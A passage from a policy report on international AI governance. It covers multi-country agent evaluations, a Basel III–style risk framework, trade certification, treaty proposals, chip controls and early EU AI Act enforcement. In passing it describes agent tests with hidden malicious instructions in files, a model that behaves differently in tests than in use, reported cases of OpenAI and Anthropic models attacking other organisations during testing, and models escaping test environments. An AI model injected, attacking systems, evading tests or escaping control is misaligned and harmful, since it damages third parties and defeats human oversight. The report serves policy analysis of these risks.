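The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. In one half of the exercise, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but included a file with a hidden malicious instruction, or required the agent to notice that it was about to reveal a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real effects.

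The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools, and around 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English ended in such breakdowns. So a regulator who saw only the pass rate could not tell a dangerous agent from an incompetent one. The two AI judges disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, and were usually more lenient.

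In the other half, institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two models hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the success rate most, while different instructions made no significant difference. Increasing the randomness of the answers made one model worse but not the other. For about half of the 79 challenges in the easier set, the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been misleading. The estimates became more certain over the first five attempts but hardly improved after that.

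These exercises provide less evidence on whether different institutes would get the same result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the language exercise because Kenya's institute graded answers in Kiswahili but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Australia and Japan did run their own tests in one language each. To find out how much a result depends on the tester, the network could have several institutes independently evaluate the same model for the same ability, a design closer to the Basel study of banks.

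The July 2026 guidance turns some of these lessons into common practice. Under it, evaluators should score every model by the same criteria, check AI judges against human ones, and keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final result. The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, and it sets no pass mark. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, which are the tests a standard for catastrophic risk would need most. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

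Even this technical work involves national interests. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, reported in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

### Basel III translated for AI

Mehta's paper, presented in July 2026, makes the most detailed use of bank rules. He argues that most AI safety rules assess one model at a time and so don't cover risks that build up across companies. A jailbreak that works on one company's agent may also work on its rivals' agents before any of them can respond. His system adapts six mechanisms from Basel III and would begin as a voluntary scheme for models that companies use internally, often before release.

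| Mechanism in banking | Mehta's version for AI | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that rises with risk | More testing, auditing and restrictions for riskier models | No full equivalent |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | A stricter tier for "systemically important" AI developers | The EU's category of models with systemic risk |
| Buffers that grow during a credit boom | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge | Nothing |
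| Public disclosure of risks | Disclosure of compute, test results and incidents | EU duties and companies' own reports |
| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | Parts of some company policies |
| Technical expertise at central banks | A government unit with its own AI specialists | The British, American and EU institutes |

Three numbers would determine how strict the controls on a model are. The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage the model could do:

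compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. Mehta's invented example is an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. With an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, it would score 3.15 × 10²⁵. But its developer has disclosed too little for the regulator to determine these values, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the example's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. Using the top of the range gives developers a reason to disclose more.

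The second number is the total hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access to the model. In the example, the company's own staff spend 1,200 hours, which count as 360 because the staff aren't independent. Outside contractors and a government institute bring the total to 588 weighted hours, short of the required 1,000. The third number is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. The regulator responds by restricting the agent's network access, stopping it from writing to software that other systems use, and ordering an independent evaluation.

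The controls would also tighten across the industry during a surge. Mehta proposes an index based on how fast compute-at-risk is rising at the leading developers, scores on standard agent tests, and any crossing of a danger threshold. Officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how far to tighten the controls. Bank regulators use a measure of excess credit in the same way.

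This index scores systems relative to the most autonomous one, which always scores 1. If that system became much more autonomous, its score would stay at 1 and the other systems' scores would fall. Total compute-at-risk could therefore fall just as AI became more dangerous, and only the agent tests and danger thresholds would show the increased danger.

Mehta expects companies to game the numbers, as banks gamed their risk weights. He suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's figures and the standard ones, and outside audits. These measures borrow from Basel III's output floor. They would probably help most with factors an auditor can check, such as which tools an agent can use. They would do little about a model that behaves differently in tests than in actual use.

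### Is there such a thing as AI capital?

The mapping assumes that AI has some measurable counterpart to bank capital, which absorbs losses. A thousand hours of testing may make an accident less likely, but they don't absorb the damage if one happens.

This difference matters most when regulators loosen the rules. Bank regulators let banks draw on their buffers in a downturn because the capital is meant to cover losses and keep the banks lending. Mehta would relax AI controls when progress slows, partly because he thinks rules that adjust this way are more likely to survive politically. But a model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so when progress slows. Relaxing the controls would make more sense when safeguards have improved or the danger has proved smaller than people feared.

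Mehta acknowledges that "AI capital" is harder to verify than financial capital and that no accounts exist to audit. Markets don't continually reprice an AI developer's risk, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. He replies that he is copying the function of the bank rules rather than their exact form, and that trials should test the numbers before anyone relies on them. This reply is reasonable for disclosure, shutdown plans and stricter rules for the largest developers, which don't need a counterpart to capital, but it is less convincing for the buffers.

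The closest equivalent to real capital would be money set aside to compensate victims, which American nuclear operators promise to provide through their shared liability scheme. This money could cover a large but limited accident. No company could hold enough for a catastrophe, so a standard for the worst risks has to rely on prevention.

### Writing rules for a moving target

An international standard can easily take three years to agree. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(36/d) in that time.

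| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times | About 13 working weeks |
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 times | Almost a working week |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times | One working day |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a threshold of eight hours that seemed distant when talks began would be out of date after one year. Over seven and a half years, the time between the first proposal for Basel II and its planned start, task length would grow by a factor of almost six million, reaching tasks that would take one person centuries. Progress could slow if developers run short of chips, money or useful training methods, or it could speed up, so regulators should plan for a wide range of speeds.

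One option is to fix the required outcome and revise the tests often. A rule could forbid the release of a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, while a separate document sets out how to test for this. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for AI rules in general. Laws would state what is acceptable, and numbered versions of a technical standard would set out how to show that a system complies. Their measures cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so frontier risks would need others. Mehta proposes reviewing his reporting format at least once a year and allowing emergency changes. By contrast, ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years.

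Automatic triggers avoid another round of negotiation. Regulators could agree in advance that any model crossing a danger threshold must have stronger security and an independent evaluation before its developer uses it more widely. They might find it easier to agree before they know whose model will cross first. But a trigger needs a reliable measurement, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol set it off could depend on which of METR's three estimates regulators used. They could reduce that risk by using several tests and applying the stricter controls whenever the results conflict.

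Legislatures can also delegate technical updates. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ compute threshold, subject to objections from the Parliament and member governments. California delegates less. A state department recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. An international body could update its tests as the EU does, with each change taking effect after a few months unless enough members object. ICAO already updates its aviation standards this way.

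Delegation raises the same problem as risk weights, because a small technical change can hide a political decision. A committee could change a model's measured time horizon by a factor of 24 just by changing how testers score cheating, and so move the model above or below a legal threshold. Before any new method takes effect, the committee should therefore run it on models it has already tested and publish the old and new results side by side.

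## Whether AI standards could be enforced without a treaty

A well-designed test does little if developers can fail or skip it without penalty. As with bank rules, to deter violations, the chance of detection times the resulting loss must exceed the gain from breaking the rule (p × L > G). People who want to enforce AI standards through trade hope to increase the loss, L. Supporters of a treaty worry more about the chance of detection, p, because undetected breaches can't be punished. Opponents of common restrictions doubt that governments know enough yet to choose a rule worth enforcing.

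### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a detailed plan for using trade. Governments would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify whole jurisdictions, much as American aviation officials rate other countries' regulators. The plan has six steps:

1. The IAIO works with national regulators to write a minimum standard for AI companies, large data centres and the governments that oversee them.
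2. Each country puts the standard into its own law, for example through three licences. A developer needs one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The company needs another, which depends on its security and its past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips need the third, and may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
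3. IAIO auditors check the country's law and its ability to enforce it. A country too small to inspect companies itself can ask the IAIO to do it.
4. Certified countries ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country.
5. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified countries.
6. After a transition period, a country can keep its certificate only if its own law contains these trade restrictions.

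The plan's last step, which is optional, would give countries a reason to punish one another for falling short. No country had such a reason in 2014, so the EU could ignore its poor Basel grade. Under the plan, a certified country that declined to punish others that fell short would lose its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcement only by acting together. But Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse if a key market left.

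The plan needs no treaty, because each country would act under its own trade law. National regulators would inspect their own companies, which would make it harder for foreign governments to learn trade secrets. A few countries could start and let others join later. World trade law allows restrictions for safety or essential security as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A country that restricted trade for safety would still need good evidence, which the EU lacked in the dispute over hormone-treated beef.

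The evidence that such a system would work is mixed. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But a trade treaty may succeed because its members want to trade, which doesn't show that trade can enforce a safety rule that countries dislike. Trager and colleagues also report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, though they admit that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

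Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban. They can see where a ship or aircraft comes from, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design an imported pump. The ban would work better on AI services sold directly to customers, because the buyer at least knows the seller.

### What an international body would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) begins by listing eight functions that need to be performed: supporting safety research, building agreement on risks and benefits, developing frontier AI, giving more countries access to it, setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

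Several organisations could divide this work. Ho and colleagues describe a commission of scientists to assess the risks, a joint laboratory for safety research, and a public-private partnership to develop AI and spread access to it. A fourth body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It is the closest of the four to the IAIO, and Trager is an author of both papers.

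Monitoring could range from mild to very intrusive. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Auditors could assess national regulators, as FATF and ICAO do. Inspectors could also look for large data centres and visit them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, because governments fear both that others will cheat undetected and that inspectors will learn their secrets. They suggest that software might check a large training run without revealing how the developer built the model.

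### A treaty that can require a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and concluded that the risks call for a treaty. It proposed a conditional treaty, under which developers could continue unless public auditors found that a model posed an unacceptable risk.

AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' internal workings as well as their answers. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make sure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each used.

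Governments would verify compliance by tracking chip sales and customs records, using satellite images and electricity use to find data centres, and inspecting sites. Some would be "challenge" inspections, which one country can request when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models. Scholefield and colleagues say it could be effective only if the United States and China joined.

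A binding commitment has some value even before anyone checks compliance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) summarises research on why states choose hard law, meaning precise obligations that a third party can interpret and enforce. Hard law makes states' promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences, and it limits attempts to renegotiate.

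The best reason to insist on verification is that some AI failures may be impossible to correct. Bank regulators have learned mainly from crises and written better rules afterwards, but an AI system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to do that. Scholefield and colleagues quote a warning that such a loss of control could lead to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", though experts disagree about how likely this is.

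A level of risk that is acceptable in banking could therefore be far too high for AI. If ten AI developers each kept to Basel II's target of one failure in a thousand years, with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 30 years would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Irreversibility also changes the compliance condition so that detection counts only if it comes before the disaster, because there may be nobody left afterwards to impose a penalty.

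But signing a treaty doesn't raise p by itself. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an AI treaty and devices built into chips as the least. Chips already in use might need to be replaced or modified. Their treaty relies on evaluations to decide when development must stop, but they accept that evaluations are immature. They also recognise that the public may support strong measures only after AI has caused serious harm, which would be too late if the first serious harm were irreversible.

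### The case for waiting

The American government opposes common restrictions, or at least those an international body would set. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" is partly about who makes the rules. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that he has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies and has made American dominance in AI a priority. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

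A more persuasive argument is that nobody yet knows where to set the limit. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed have compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the strictest is one ten-thousandth of the most lenient. Testers can also get very different results from the same model. Romano's objection to harmonised rules, that every country would make the same mistake, is therefore stronger for AI than for banking.

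Still, uncertainty about the right threshold is a better argument for a rule that regulators can change quickly than for no rule. Waiting makes most sense if early mistakes will be small and visible, and supporters of a treaty doubt that they will be. The American government also accepts some restrictions on AI, since it limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

Countries could share information without agreeing on any limit. Wasi and colleagues propose that each AI system carry a "manifest", a file in a standard format that software can read, listing the system's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. Each regulator would apply its own legal threshold to the same file. Wasi and colleagues call laws "indispensable" and don't oppose common restrictions, but a government that opposes such restrictions could still adopt the format.

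The idea has a precedent in the "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. The United States made these lists a security requirement for software suppliers through an executive order and government purchasing rules, without negotiating a treaty. Governments could likewise buy only AI systems that come with a manifest.

A shared format would help regulators compare models, but would do less to stop a developer from lying. Wasi and colleagues point out that a digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a test result since the developer signed it, but not that the developer ran a fair test. They want independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data. This would raise p for a false report, but would add nothing to L unless a national regulator or a large customer acted on the auditors' findings.

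### Europe's first months of enforcement

The EU is testing how much a regulator can achieve just by controlling access to its market. It regulates companies that offer models in Europe and doesn't certify their home countries. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine developers and restrict access to their models.

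Suppose a company has a turnover of €30 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, and would gain €1.5 billion by skipping safety work to release a model early. The maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, is €900 million, so it would not deter the company even if detection were certain. Losing a year of European sales would cost up to €6 billion, which would deter the company if the chance of exclusion were above 25 percent. The power to close the market is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine. But closing the market would also take the model away from European firms and public services that depend on it, so a company may doubt that the Commission would do so.

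So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that some of the companies contacted were Chinese. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

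In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations during tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the incidents the first enforcement test of the rules. According to Newsit, citing Bloomberg, the Commission wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations based in the EU. It planned to open formal investigations in December or January, but its spokesperson said it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

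The companies may argue that the AI Act didn't apply. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Some say it covers only models already on the market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the European market. Even if the official is right, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped.

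The EU also depends on companies to report their own incidents. If the Commission punished companies mainly for breaches they had disclosed, others would have a reason to report less. It could avoid this by penalising concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

### Dangerous use before any sale

A company can use a dangerous model for its own research long before selling it. An import ban does not apply during that time because there is nothing to import, so the company would lose almost nothing if it were caught breaking the standard. It is also unlikely to be caught, because outsiders cannot see the model. The gain could be very large if the model helped the company build its next one faster than its rivals.

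The licences proposed by Trager and colleagues would cover such a model, since a developer would have to notify its regulator before training began. But that regulator must exist and be willing to act. If the company's home country never joined, other countries would again have to rely on threatening its future sales. The conditional treaty would also cover such a model, because it provides for tests during development, but only in countries that have ratified it.

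Home governments could close much of this gap without an international agreement by requiring developers to let inspectors test models in internal use. An agreement would still help, because a government may hesitate to slow its own companies while foreign ones carry on.

### Models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the release is easy to detect, but the penalty comes too late. People can copy the files within hours, and neither a fine nor a treaty can retrieve them. The penalty may also mean only a small loss for a developer that earns little from selling the model. Trager and colleagues note that using a model takes far less computing power than building one, so chip controls would not stop many of the people who download the model from using it.

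Under the AI Act, an open licence doesn't exempt a developer from the duties for models with systemic risk, as Arab 48 explains. The Commission can enforce those duties against a developer with other business in Europe, but it has little leverage over a developer with no other business there.

Regulators therefore have to act before publication. A voluntary standard could specify which tests developers should run first, and many might follow it to protect their reputations. But a determined developer could ignore it, so only a licensing law in the developer's own country would reliably stop publication. Every country able to produce such a model would need a similar law, because a single release makes the model available everywhere.

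### How far chip controls reach

Advanced chips are the best target for enforcement because so few companies make them. TSMC makes most of the leading ones in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments can count chips, trace shipments and block further sales, which raises both p and L. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry that would give each chip an identity number and record its owner.

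Exporting countries can coordinate their controls without a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological materials, are informal arrangements whose members agree on what to control and then apply their own export laws. Such groups follow a "no undercut" policy, so a buyer refused by one member can't simply turn to another. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China.

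But a threat to cut off supplies works only if compliance would restore them. Under the certification plan, a certificate would be necessary but not sufficient for buying controlled chips. If the United States kept the best chips from China even after China met the standard, China would lose nothing more by breaking it, and L would be close to zero. Export controls that aim to hold a rival back are therefore hard to use to reward safe behaviour. They also encourage the rival to build its own factories, which would later weaken the threat.

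Better training methods will reduce p as well. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips for a month today would need 1,000 in two years and 100 in four, far below the 1,000-chip licensing threshold. Chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability and make very large projects visible, but to keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold until it included ordinary businesses.

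### Military secrecy

The certification plan covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies and think arms control will take longer. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

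Governments often don't publish their rules for military AI, so a researcher who finds none can't tell whether any exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence partly for this reason. The main obstacle to enforcing a voluntary standard in military laboratories is detecting violations, since a government is unlikely to let foreign auditors in. A government may also see a very large gain in breaking the standard if it thinks AI could decide a war.

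A civilian standard can still do some good, because armies buy models from the same companies that serve the public. If a developer must secure and test a model before releasing it, the military version may benefit from some of that work. But a company or government could label a project military to escape the rules. A treaty could close that loophole only if the parties accepted inspections of some secret sites, or found a way to monitor computing power without revealing what it was used for.

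### Can anyone make the United States or China comply?

Most countries would lose a lot without access to American or Chinese AI, European customers and advanced chips. L is large for them, so making market access conditional on a standard could work well even if they disliked it. L is much smaller for the United States and China, which both have big home markets and leading developers. Other governments cannot easily give up American chips and cloud services, and according to Newsit, even formal investigations of two American companies are expected to increase tension between Washington and Brussels.

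A treaty wouldn't solve this by itself, because neither country has to sign and either could withdraw, but it could lower G. Much of the gain from unsafe speed comes from getting ahead of the rival or not falling behind, so each government would have less reason to race if it could see that the other was holding back. This makes p the decisive term between the two countries, and a promise that neither could check would probably not last.

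The agreement wouldn't have to be a treaty. In autumn 1991 the American and Soviet presidents, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, which took thousands of them out of service without a long negotiation. But the pledges included no inspections, and the United States could not later confirm how many weapons Russia had destroyed. An informal deal on AI could begin just as quickly if each side first offered evidence the other could check, such as the location and electricity use of its largest data centres. A binding text would be much more useful for inspections inside the data centres, which would need detailed rules on access and secrecy.

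### Which tasks need more than soft standards

The functions that Ho and colleagues list need very different amounts of enforcement. The table adapts their list and adds some of the harder cases.

| Task | Are soft standards enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and a shared account of the risks | Yes | Money and access to models |
| Common tests, reporting formats and definitions of incidents | Yes, since most users gain when they match | Frequent updates |
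| Helping countries with small agencies | Yes | Trained staff and funding |
| Making foreign companies follow safety rules | Only if they need the market | National power to exclude a product |
| Controlling chip exports | For coordination between suppliers | Export laws and customs checks |
| Checking models before release or in internal use | No | A regulator with the right to enter, test and order a pause |
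| Restraining secret projects in the United States or China | No | Inspections both sides accept, probably under a binding agreement |

For most of these tasks, the missing powers are ones a national government could grant. A country that gave an AI regulator powers like those of a bank supervisor could enforce a soft standard on its own developers, and a country with a large market could also enforce it on many foreign developers. Governments could then limit a treaty to the last row of the table. The treaty would cover only the largest training projects, which are the easiest to find while they still need so many chips.
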